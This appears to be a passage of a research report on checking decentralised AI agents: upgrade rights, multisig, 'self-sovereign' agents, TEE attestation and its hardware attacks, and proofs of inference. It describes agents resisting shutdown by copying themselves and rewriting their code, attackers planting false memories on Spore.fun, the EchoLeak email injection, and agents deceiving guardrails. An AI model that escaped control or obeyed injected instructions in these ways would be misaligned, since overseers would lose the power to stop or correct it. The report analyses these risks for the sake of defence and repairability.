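**Contract upgrades.** A smart contract's code is normally permanent, but developers can split a contract in two. One contract, the proxy, stays at a fixed address, keeps the data and passes each request to a second contract that holds the rules. Whoever has the upgrade right can point the proxy to a contract with new rules. *ERC-8004 Upgradeable Implementation* describes versions of all three registries built this way. An upgrade could change who may edit or sell an entry, so a careful client would check who holds the upgrade right and whether upgrades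 take effect immediately.

#### Several signatures

Requiring several signatures protects against the theft of a single key, but it can also lock out owners who lose their keys. Suppose that each key has a 5% chance of theft and a 5% chance of loss in a year, and that what happens to one key does not affect the others. If any two of three keys can approve a change, the chance that a thief gets enough keys in a year is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%.

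| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can change the agent | Chance that the owners can no longer change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring two of three keys makes both theft and being locked out less likely than relying on a single key. Requiring all three makes theft very unlikely but leaves the owners with a one-in-seven chance of being unable to repair their agent. These figures are illustrative, and too optimistic if one person keeps all three keys on the same laptop.

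One of the signers can be a program. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes wallets in which a policy service holds a share of the signing key and contributes it only when a payment meets set conditions. This gives the service a veto without letting it spend money alone. Updates could work the same way, with a service that signs only if the new version has passed review.

#### Waiting periods

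A waiting period before a change takes effect gives clients time to leave and the real owner time to stop a thief. It works only if somebody is watching for changes, and it also delays urgent repairs.

Waiting periods can also help when an owner dies. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, describe ERC-7878, an Ethereum standard that lets a token's owner record a will and appoint executors. Once the executors announce the death, a set period must pass before the tokens go to the heir. Most of the paper is about a fictional standard, dated 2035, that Hu and Fangting wrote to attack. In one attack, thieves bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and then inherit the agents. The fictional designers respond by adding a challenge period, during which the owner can cancel the transfer by proving that they are alive. Each such repair adds an institution like the notaries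 and courts that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary.

### The case for an agent that nobody can change

All of these rules leave somebody able to alter the agent. Some developers want to prevent anyone from doing so. They run the agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area meant to keep the machine's operator out, and let the agent generate keys that no person ever sees. They call such agents self-sovereign.

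Hu and colleagues interviewed eight people who had worked with decentralised agents and analysed eight public talks. Distrust of human operators was the main motive. One developer asked how people who deposit money with an agent can know that nobody will hijack it or add a back door. Another said that investors trust an agent with its own keys because no person can suddenly sell its holdings. The researchers found most interviewees through personal referrals, so the study is a good source of arguments but does not measure how common each view is.

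These arguments apply to the firm's auditor too. If nobody can change the agent, a criminal cannot bribe its owner to add an instruction that hides certain flaws, and a new owner cannot exploit its reputation. All its ratings apply to the same version. The developer can still improve on it by publishing a separate agent, and clients can decide whether to switch.

### The cost of losing the power to repair

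An agent that nobody can change also keeps its faults. One interviewee had worked on Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue their own tokens and produce successor agents. Attackers flooded an agent's Twitter feed with messages about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own. Removing a false memory like this requires some form of access, which a sealed design prevents. In another interviewee's application, agents published content that the community objected to but could not delete.

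Hu and colleagues recognise that people who seal an agent because they don't trust its operators must then trust a language model that makes mistakes and can be manipulated. A kill switch would help, but it would give a person the control that the design was meant to remove. One developer added that it is hard to prove an agent has stopped for good, because someone may start another copy.

Older blockchain programs have been hard to stop when nobody had planned for repair. Hu and Fangting recall that halting The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, required a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network in 2016. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) gives the example of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. Its contracts kept running after a court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison in 2024. Hu and Rong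 call this an "incapacitation gap", in which a known person cannot stop the system, and distinguish it from an "accountability gap", in which nobody can find a responsible person. The identity checks in the previous section help only with the accountability gap. Outsiders still had some influence over Tornado Cash, because sanctions sharply reduced its use once other companies complied with them.

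### How hard existing agents are to stop

Most agents are easier to stop than "self-sovereign" suggests. An interviewee told Hu and colleagues that most would collapse if someone cut off their data feeds or access to outside services. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) examine who could intervene at each layer an agent depends on, from the network cables to the hardware. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own cryptocurrency holdings, depended on an account that Twitter could suspend.

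The evidence on Spore.fun conflicts. *Sovereign Agents* states that even the original developers cannot terminate its agents. In the earlier interviews, a developer described a kill switch that stops an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. Both accounts could be true if the rule runs automatically and the developers cannot trigger it. That would be a poor safety rule, because a falling token price could stop an agent but a person who noticed it doing harm could not.

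Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out four levels of independence:

1. A sponsor pays for the agent and can stop it by ending the process or withdrawing its access.
2. The agent earns at least as much as it spends, but its host can still shut it down.
3. The agent rents new machines and copies itself to them faster than others can remove the copies.
4. It also rewrites its own code and strategies to keep working when conditions change.

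They wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet, partly because agents struggled to earn a steady income. This will probably become easier as models improve. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* predicts that such agents will appear sooner or later, but notes that the rogue agents in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face did not copy their weights or look for replacement computing power.

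### Sharing the power to change and to stop

Developers can compromise between a permanent lock and full control by one person, for example by locking the agent for a limited time. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) cites an agent called tee_hee_he, which held the only keys to its own account and wallet and shut out even its developers for a set period. The paper's own design is less strict, since a single operator can still halt the agent.

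Another option is to keep an update route inside the protected hardware and let a group control it. A developer in the interview study described a key system that accepts updates from a single key, from several signers together or under the rules of a DAO, an organisation whose members vote through smart contracts. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong point to two failures of shared control: low turnout and votes that the largest token holders dominate. They still regard these arrangements as different in kind from full self-sovereignty, because people can act together to override the agent.

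It also helps to separate the power to stop an agent from the power to change it. A single trusted person could be allowed to pause the agent immediately, while releasing a new version would require several signatures and a waiting period. Someone who stole the pause key could then interrupt the service but not rewrite the prompt or take the money. A pause could still do damage halfway through a trade, so the designer has to specify what happens to unfinished jobs.

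Revoking a registry entry is weaker than pausing the agent. Concordium's *CIS-8004* (2026), an agent registry standard for the Concordium blockchain, includes functions for revoking an agent and recording its status. New clients who check the registry would be warned, but the agent could keep working for anyone who already had its address.

A permanent lock makes the most sense for a short program with one fixed task, such as holding a payment until both sides agree, because people can read all of it before they rely on it. The case for a lock is much weaker for an agent built on a language model, because many of its faults appear only in use. An agent that will hold clients' money for years should be repairable, and several people should share the power to repair it.

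The firm needs less than that from its auditor. It can ask the owner to freeze one logged version until the report arrives and to include that version's hash in the signed report. The owner can keep the right to stop the job if something goes wrong, and can update the agent once the job is finished.

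## Check what software the host is running

Even after the owner freezes a version, the host can load a different program and send the firm the hash of the approved one. So the firm needs evidence from the machine that the host cannot forge.

Remote attestation is meant to show what software a host is running. It depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), the hardware-protected area that developers of self-sovereign agents use to shut out human operators. On a server, this area is often a whole virtual machine, a software version of a computer with its own operating system. One physical server runs many virtual machines, and a control program called the hypervisor divides the processor and memory among them. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read and alter every virtual machine on the server. A confidential virtual machine, which can be built with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP,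 encrypts its memory with keys that the hypervisor does not have.

### Remote attestation step by step

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the general procedure. For the auditing agent it could run like this:

1. The host starts the agent inside the TEE. As the software loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, the measurement, and keeps it where the host should not be able to edit it.
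2. The firm picks a fresh random number, known as a nonce, and sends it to the agent.
3. The agent hashes the nonce together with its own public key and passes the result to the hardware. The hardware puts this hash and the measurement into an attestation report, then signs the report with a protected key.
4. The firm checks the signature. A chain of certificates links the signing key to a root key that the maker publishes, and each certificate vouches for the next key in the chain.
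5. The firm compares the measurement with a published reference value for the approved version.
6. The firm hashes its nonce and the agent's public key itself and checks that the result matches the hash in the report. It can then encrypt its code for that key and require the agent to sign the finished audit with it.

The hardware signs the pair (m, d), where m is the measurement and d = Hash(n, k) for the nonce n and the agent's public key k. A host that loaded other software would get a report with the wrong m, and without the signing key it could not forge a report with the correct m.

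The reference value usually differs from the manifest hash in the previous section, because the hardware measures a machine as it starts, often including firmware and parts of the operating system. The owner therefore has to publish the reference value alongside the manifest, and a reproducible build lets outsiders compute it themselves.

Step 6 can also connect the software to the registry entry. If k belongs to the wallet that answered the firm's identity challenge, the firm knows that the attested program can use that wallet, but someone else may be able to use it too. An owner who created the key on a laptop and loaded it into the TEE could have kept a copy, so someone has to read the code and confirm that the agent generates the key inside the TEE and never exports it.

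The firm should check these items:

| Item | What the firm wants to see | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | It ends at the maker's root key | The hardware is not genuine |
| Measurement | It equals the reference value | The host loaded other software |
| Hash of nonce and key | It equals the firm's own result | The report is old or belongs to another agent |
| Firmware version | It includes current security fixes | The machine has known weaknesses |
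| Debug setting | Off | The operator can read the agent's memory |

### How a graphics processor joins the chain

Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary confidential virtual machine leaves that memory, and the model weights in it, exposed to the hypervisor.

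Recent Nvidia GPUs have a confidential mode that closes this gap. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains how the GPU connects to the main processor. The GPU starts in a protected state and produces its own attestation report. It releases the keys for its encrypted link to the main processor only after the attestation chain passes its checks. On servers with several GPUs, the links between the GPUs are also encrypted. The client receives one report on the virtual machine and another on the GPU.

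The client also has to know that both reports describe the same computer. The software in the virtual machine normally establishes this, so the GPU's report is only as reliable as the main processor's.

If the auditor calls a model hosted by another company, the auditor has no GPU of its own to attest. An attestation of its machine then covers its code and the address it calls, but not the model that answers.

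### Mistakes in reading a genuine report

A valid signature shows that genuine hardware signed the report, but the firm cannot tell what software was measured without a reference value to compare the measurement with. Even with a published value, the firm may learn little about what the software does. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay from the first half of 2026 by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, examines the large clouds. Google signs the measurements of its firmware but does not publish the source code, so outsiders cannot rebuild it. On Microsoft's Azure, the processor measures a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's system, and the customer's own measurements arrive by a separate route. A client who checks only the processor's measurement has therefore not checked the customer's system.

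A stale report, saved while the host was still running the approved auditor, is easier to spot because it contains the wrong nonce. But even in a report with a fresh nonce, the measurement describes what the machine loaded at launch, so it may not change when an intruder breaks into a running agent through a fault in its code.

A third mistake, particularly likely with agents, is measuring a program that later fetches its instructions from outside. If the auditor downloads its system prompt after launch, the measurement stays the same whatever the prompt contains. The measured program should either reject any prompt whose hash is not in its own code or add the hash of whatever it loads to the attestation report.

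A client also cannot easily be sure that its connection leads to the machine that produced the report. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the encryption used by secure websites. The researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection. None stopped an attacker from relaying a legitimate server's evidence while the client encrypted its data to a malicious machine. The weakness affects working systems, including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. The protocol checks which software is running but not where the server is, so correct software on a compromised machine can pass.

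### Attestation designs made for agents

Researchers have adapted attestation to agents with designs that differ mostly in how much of the agent they cover and who produces the evidence.

| Design | What it checks | Source of the evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | Agent code, model, adapters and prompts | AMD processor and Nvidia GPU | Physical attacks |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | A safety filter and the program around it | Amazon's Nitro system | The agent itself |
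| Agent Trust Infrastructure | Model, tools and system prompt | The host's own software | A host that lies |

Omega, Bodea and colleagues' platform, covers the most. It puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and separates them with hardware privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the management software at the next, and the agents and model service at the lowest. The platform treats every prompt, model and adapter (a small add-on that adjusts a model) as untrusted until it has measured the component and added it to the agent's attested identity. A user calls a function with a nonce and receives a report.

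Attesting everything from scratch for each action would be slow. Bodea and colleagues found that a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent took about 18 seconds to start. Omega instead measures the stable parts once, including the hardware and the management software, and produces short reports on the parts that change. It roughly matched the speed of unprotected deployments and cut message delay between agents by more than a factor of ten compared with using one virtual machine per agent. It also records each action in a tamper-evident log and checks tool calls against the user's policy. The design assumes that the hardware works correctly and does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which leak secrets through signs such as timing.

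Proof-of-Guardrail is designed to cover much less. A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's inputs, answers or tool calls. Jin and colleagues wanted developers to be able to prove that a public guardrail had run while keeping their agent private. The TEE measures the guardrail and a wrapper program, and the wrapper then loads the agent as a secret input. For each answer, the hardware signs the measurement and a hash of the request and response.

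Jin and colleagues tested their design on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as the model. They changed a line of the guardrail code in 10 runs, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the agent's response in another 100, and the checks caught all 210 changes. Any correct hash or signature check would catch such changes, so this mainly tests the implementation. The agent's prompt could change every day without affecting the measurement. For the firm's auditor, the design would prove that a filter had examined the audit but not that the reviewed auditor had written it. Jin and colleagues also warn that an agent able to run commands inside the TEE might get around the guardrail, and suggest letting developers load only text prompts.

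*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) comes closest to addressing the firm's fear that the auditor's prompt will be changed. Before an agent's model runs, ATI compares the model, a tool and the hash of the system prompt with the approved versions. Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations whose agents exchange requests. For most attacks they ran 75 trials, using five models, five wordings and three repetitions of each combination, and a panel of models judged whether each attack had succeeded.

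| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 0% | 100% |
| A changed system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| A poisoned tool | 81% | 100% |

In the first column, the agents' behaviour stopped none of the model swaps, because the replacement, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the work. With an altered prompt, the model refused to follow the new instructions about a quarter of the time. The perfect scores in the second column are less informative, because the whole simulation ran in one program, which compared its own record of what was running with its own record of what should be. The simulation included no protected hardware and no dishonest host. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI cannot detect false reports from a compromised host, which is the main danger in an open marketplace. ATI does catch unauthorised changes on a machine whose operator is honest,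 and it adds only about 174 microseconds per request. A marketplace could combine ATI's comparisons with measurements from a TEE.

### What protected hardware costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same Nvidia B200 server with protection on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in low figures, but the comparison is careful and they also publish the bad results.

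| Workload | Loss of speed with protection |
|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, large model, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, large model, long answers | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Untuned software or unfavourable workloads | 30–40% |

Most of the slowdown comes from communicating with the GPU, whose calculations were hardly affected. Sending a single command to the GPU took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because the command passes through an encrypted channel. In a simplified imitation of a language model, each step needed about 181 commands and took 2.4 times as long with protection. When the software recorded the commands in advance and submitted them as one batch, the slowdown fell to 4%. A host that complains of a 35% slowdown may therefore have a fixable software problem.

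These figures leave out start-up and attestation. Jin and colleagues found that creating an attestation on Amazon's system took about 98 milliseconds and verifying it took 5. Running their agent and guardrails there increased response times by 25% to 38%, because traffic passed through extra encryption and network relays. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent. At the median x402 payment of $0.0012, an agent would need 160 jobs an hour to pay for the protected server.

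### What a valid report leaves unproven

A valid report can show that a particular program ran and, with the right design, that it produced a particular answer, but not that the program works well. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they used, caught only 54% of unsafe content. A malicious developer can also test harmful text against a public guardrail until some gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that deceives its own guardrail and misleads its users, yet still presents genuine proof that the guardrail ran. They therefore insist that nobody should advertise the method as proof of safety.

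Malicious inputs are another problem. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak sensitive data without any action by the user. Attestation would not have helped, because the email did not change Copilot's code. In the ATI experiments, hidden instructions of this kind failed 51% of the time with no defences and 52% of the time with all the blocking checks on.

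Much of an agent's memory may also lie outside the protected area. Forough and colleagues place storage and retrieval services outside the attested boundary or only partly within it. Encryption can keep the host from reading stored memory, but the host may still be able to supply an outdated copy unless the agent checks that it has the latest one. And if an earlier client persuaded the auditor that a dangerous library was safe, a TEE would protect that false memory too.

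Outside tools need their own evidence. The attested program can check a tool's security certificate, which shows that the program reached the right server but not that the server's answer can be trusted. When an agent hands part of a job to another agent, the firm would also need a report from every agent in the chain and proof of what each one passed to the next. Forough and colleagues list this as an open problem and found no established system that protects an agent from end to end.

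### Forged reports for under $1,000

All of this assumes that the host cannot forge a report. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge one with less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The researchers obtained secret attestation keys from Intel machines that still had the highest trust rating. With such a key they could sign a report for any software, running without any protection, and the usual checks accepted it. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD hardware. The forged Intel reports undermined Nvidia's protection as well, since the researchers could present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence at the time that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

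The result matters most in markets where nobody knows the hosts. Large cloud companies keep their servers behind guards, cameras and biometric locks, so an outsider would struggle to get the equipment near one. An anonymous host may have the server at home, with unlimited time and a direct interest in cheating. $1,000 would be a trivial expense for a host hoping to steal the deposits in the firm's program. One stolen key can also be used to create any number of false hosts, because it can sign reports for any machine. The client can't tell the difference, because an ordinary attestation report doesn't prove where the processor is.

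AMD and Intel did not promise a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats attacks of this type as out of scope. SecurityWeek reports that both companies had responded the same way to two similar attacks on older memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel believes an update cannot repair the memory encryption in existing processors.

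That position is consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with how cloud companies promote confidential computing. They offer it as protection from the cloud provider itself, which is the party with physical access.

### Proof of where a machine is housed

The main proposals assume that physical attacks work and try to establish who has the machine. In one approach, the company that runs the data centre signs a statement that a particular processor is in its care. *Physical integrity* reports that Amazon and Azure already provide such signatures with their attestations. It found none for TDX and SEV-SNP machines on Google's cloud at the time of publication, although work on one was reportedly under way. Amazon's Nitro does not encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's systems do, so a client has to trust Amazon fully.

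Intel has published a standard called Platform Ownership Endorsement that would let any hosting company sign for its own processors, which would let smaller companies compete with the large clouds. If an attacker stole a machine's keys, the operator could reset the processor's identity, and the old endorsement would no longer cover it. The tools had not shipped when the essay appeared.

Proof of Cloud, an alliance of TEE projects, uses human witnesses to confirm that specific hardware is under a known provider's control, and does not need the data centre's cooperation in the same way. Somebody has to verify each processor individually. The alliance has planned stricter levels with cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but only the witness level was working in the first half of 2026. A marketplace can also keep its own list of approved processors, which Chuang and colleagues describe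 as the more restrictive option.

Each of these remedies makes the market less open. *Physical integrity* found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had admission controls or added them, and none said that a valid attestation alone would be enough to join. A reader of the essay asked whether this meant that TEEs don't work and people should just trust the big clouds. The writer replied that current TEEs fail when an attacker has the physical machine, and that a guarded data centre addresses this weakness. That is fair, but clients who turned to decentralised marketplaces to avoid the large cloud companies would end up relying on them again.

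It also leaves the danger that a government will compel a cloud company to cooperate. The essay notes that US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and can forbid the company to tell its customer. Running the same job on several hosts in different countries helps, because a single honest host can expose a false result. But each extra host also increases the risk of a leak. If the firm used three auditing hosts, its unreleased code could leak from any of them.

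### The position in late 2026

The evidence against relying on attestation alone has grown since TEE.fail. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a device with parts costing $159. An attacker who controls the server's software and has brief physical access to install the device can make an Intel TDX machine sign a false measurement. A host could then start a virtual machine with a back door and pass it off as the approved one. Intel's stricter memory protection mode does not prevent this. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes the attack as the first of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The device also interferes with protected machines on AMD hardware, though the researchers demonstrated the false measurement on Intel hardware.

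Attackers no longer need physical access, either. *Mior* (2026), published the same month, is a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. It lets a malicious hypervisor read or alter a protected virtual machine, or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL*, due to appear at a 2027 security conference, lets privileged software extract data from protected AMD machines, which could include an agent's secret key.

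Proof of location may not stop a software attack, because someone can rent an entire server in a guarded building and control its low-level software without touching the hardware. Chip makers can often fix software weaknesses through firmware updates, which they cannot do for the physical attacks. Once a fix exists, clients can reject reports from machines that lack it, so checking the firmware version is as important as checking the measurement.

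Attestation still catches an operator who loads the wrong version by mistake, and it makes cheating harder for an employee who has access to some of the software but not to the machine or its lowest layers. It now offers little protection against an anonymous host who has physical control of the server and could gain more than a few hundred dollars by cheating.

The firm should therefore accept an attestation only from a machine that a named cloud company runs and signs for. The report should also show current firmware and include the agent's key. The firm would then be trusting that company and the chip maker instead of a stranger. If the auditor's owner insists on an unidentified host, the firm should treat the code it sends as public and the audit as unverified, even if the report is valid.

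## Check that the agreed model produced the output

Even if a named cloud company vouches for the auditor's machine, the model may run on a different host, which can save money by not running it as agreed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that the host could use a smaller model, store the weights less precisely, skip layers, drop part of a long input or return a cached answer to a similar request. In an audit, the dropped part of the input could include the function that contains the mistake.

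Several methods give evidence that a particular model produced a given answer from a given input. Most begin with a commitment to the model, usually a hash of its weights, which the host publishes in advance and cannot change later. If anyone can download the model, the firm can compute the hash itself. If the weights are secret, the commitment shows only that the host keeps using the same ones, and the firm has to trust the provider's claim that they belong to the advertised model.

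### Why honest runs of one model differ

Rerunning the agreed model on the same input and comparing the answers is an unreliable check, because the answers often differ even when nobody has cheated. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. GPUs split long sums into parts, and different chips and programs add the parts in different orders.

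The same model's output can vary with the GPU and serving software. In an example from *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answers a question about England's record in the 1966 World Cup. The model gave the first of two possible answers a probability of 38% on one combination of GPU and serving software, and 50% and 56% on two others. Output can differ even between runs on one setup. In a test in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeated GPU runs produced different text from the first run. One changed word becomes part of the input for every later word, so two audit reports honestly produced with the same model can soon have little in common.

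Models also usually pick each word at random, in proportion to its probability. The host and the checker can remove this source of difference by agreeing on a seed, the number that determines the random choices, but differences caused by rounding need a separate fix.

Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as they stay within the computer's range. A developer can therefore convert a model to use only integers, with every rounding step specified. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does this for Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. The integer version's most likely next word matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Two similar models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

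Song objects that hosts don't normally run an integer version of a model, so an honest host may be unable to prove an answer it gave with ordinary arithmetic. Solberg's solution is to use the integer version to answer clients as well as to produce proofs. It generated text about as fast as an ordinary 8-bit version for a single user, and at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed for 32 users at once. The agent's manifest should then list the integer version, because a proof about that version is not evidence about the original model.

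**Tolerance thresholds.** A checker can instead accept small deviations and reject large ones. *TAO* (2025) sets a threshold for each operation, using either theoretical limits on rounding errors or measurements from honest machines. Because one early difference can change all the text that follows, the checker can also feed the host's output into the reference run and compare the probabilities at each position.

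Some cheating changes the output too little to exceed the threshold. Song tested how much work a host could skip in attention, the operation that relates each word to earlier ones. With perfect knowledge of which parts mattered least, the host could save 34–55% of the computation on inputs of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens while changing the output no more than rounding does. The client would lose little accuracy but pay for work that the host never did.

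### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference lets the firm check an answer without the weights and without trusting the host, a chip maker or another checker. A typical system works like this:

1. The host publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. The client sends the prompt and, if the model picks words at random, a number that helps set the seed.
3. The host runs the model, records the intermediate values and commits to that record too.
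4. The proving software expresses the model's rules as equations that the recorded values must satisfy.
5. It combines the equations using random numbers derived from a hash of the commitments. The host therefore cannot adapt the record to the test, and a false step will almost certainly make the combined equation fail.
6. The client checks the resulting proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

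*NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer. The host hashes the values passed from each layer to the next, so many machines can prove different layers at the same time. The hashes link the separate proofs.

A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret, but many systems that people describe as "zero-knowledge machine learning" lack this property.

Proofs used to be practical only for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a recent test on 32 processor threads still took 104 to 526 seconds to prove 16 tokens from different sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Systems built for GPUs are much faster. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, partly to expose routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model. Sable appeared the same month.

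| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 111 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 a second |
| Proving time compared with inference | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB | About 141 MB |
| Weights hidden | Yes | No |
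| What one proof covers by default | One token | The whole reply |

The overhead figure for FlashProve comes from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The other figures come from Solberg, who built the competing system. The two overheads are not directly comparable because they were measured on different models and against different baselines for ordinary inference.

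The last row matters most to the firm. By default, a FlashProve proof shows that one word was the model's most likely choice after a window of 1,024 tokens. An optional mode checks every word of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check random word choices, and a reply that the host cut short still passes. An audit report that stopped after the third of five flaws could therefore have a valid proof. Sable covers every word, the random choices and where the model stops.

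Sable's proofs leak information about the model. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits models that anyone can already download. A proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. The cost is more than 50 times the median x402 payment, but negligible for a firm about to hold millions in deposits.

**Proving only a sample.** Some systems save work by proving a few random pieces of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* applies this to a model with 70 billion parameters. The host commits to 163 pieces and proves five. One inference still took about 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent running the integer version of the model. The commitments and proofs took 21 minutes. Any sampled piece could expose a host that used the wrong model throughout, but if the host altered only one piece, a random sample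 of five would include it just 3% of the time.

Song uses sampling to prove ordinary floating-point inference while keeping the weights and prompts secret. Its default settings may not catch a host that falsifies just under half of the work in every response. Lowering this threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and increases the overhead by the same factor, about 6.6. Song needs this many samples because they depend on a hash of the host's own commitment, so a dishonest host could privately make new commitments until it got a favourable sample. Song is designed to withstand 2⁶⁴ such attempts. Its main published proof is for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds of GPU time.

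### Re-execution and disputes

A cheaper approach is to accept an answer unless somebody who reruns the job objects. A dispute procedure then finds the first wrong step without making a judge repeat everything:

1. The host posts its answer, commits to a record of the computation and locks a stake, which it loses if a challenger proves it wrong.
2. For a fixed period, anyone with the same model and input can rerun the job and challenge the answer.
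3. If there is a challenge, the two parties compare their records at the halfway point. If they agree there, the first error lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first.
4. They keep halving the disputed part until one step remains.
5. A smart contract or another referee performs that step and decides who was right.

Repeated halving narrows a computation of a billion steps to a single step in only 30 rounds, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. A project described on Ethereum's discussion forum gives challengers 24 hours, or up to 48 when the network is congested, before anyone can finalise the result. That is too long for a client who hired an agent to make a quick trade, though a firm preparing a launch can wait.

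If nobody objects, the only extra computation is one run for each checker. The method works for any model the checkers can run. The client has to trust that at least one honest party will rerun the job, as Song points out about Verde, a dispute system for machine learning. Checkers who almost never find cheating may stop looking unless someone pays them. Checkers also need the weights and the input, so the firm would have to show its unreleased code to strangers.

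Rounding differences could lead two honest parties to dispute an honestly computed answer. Verde avoids this by using operations that give identical results on different GPUs, while in TAO a dispute depends on whether the difference exceeds the tolerance.

### Compact commitments to internal values

A checker who has the model can often detect a substitution from the numbers that pass between its layers, known as activations. A different model would produce different activations even if it happened to choose the same words. Ong et al., in *TOPLOC*, turn this into a short receipt:

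1. While generating the answer, the host records selected features of the activations.
2. It encodes them with a polynomial. The receipt takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 KB for the raw values from Llama 3.1-8B.
3. The checker runs its own copy of the model on the prompt and the finished answer, then tests whether its activations match the receipt closely enough.

Checking is much faster than generating because the host has to produce the answer one word at a time, while the checker already has the whole answer and can process every position at once. Ong et al. found no false alarms and no missed substitutions in tests on several types of GPU.

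*DiFR* (2025) describes two related checks. The first needs no receipt: the checker reruns the model with the agreed random seed and measures how far the host's output tokens differ from those it expects. The second compresses the activations into fingerprints and can distinguish a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly after two output tokens.

These checks take little compute, but the checker needs the weights, the complete prompt and sometimes the seed. A client of a closed model has only its own part of the prompt. Even if the firm's auditor uses an open model, the auditor's owner would have to reveal the system prompt to the checker, and the client would have to trust the checker's verdict or run the check itself.

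*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) lets the client hold only a commitment to the weights. The host commits to all activations, then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to prove a Llama-2-7B inference with zkLLM, an older proof system. However, each check covers only a small part of the computation and reveals some of the weights.

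### Random audits with IMMACULATE

A marketplace can make expensive checks affordable by applying them to a few requests. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, designed a system for hosts that want to keep their models secret:

1. The host publishes a commitment to the full-precision model.
2. For every request, it records the numbers behind each word choice and returns a commitment to them with the answer. This takes about 1 KB per token even for the largest open models.
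3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other client's. Once an answer arrives, the auditor reveals its identity and demands a proof.
4. The host reruns the request on the full-precision model, forcing it to choose the same words, and proves how far the two sets of probabilities differ.
5. The auditor flags the answer if too many positions exceed a threshold.

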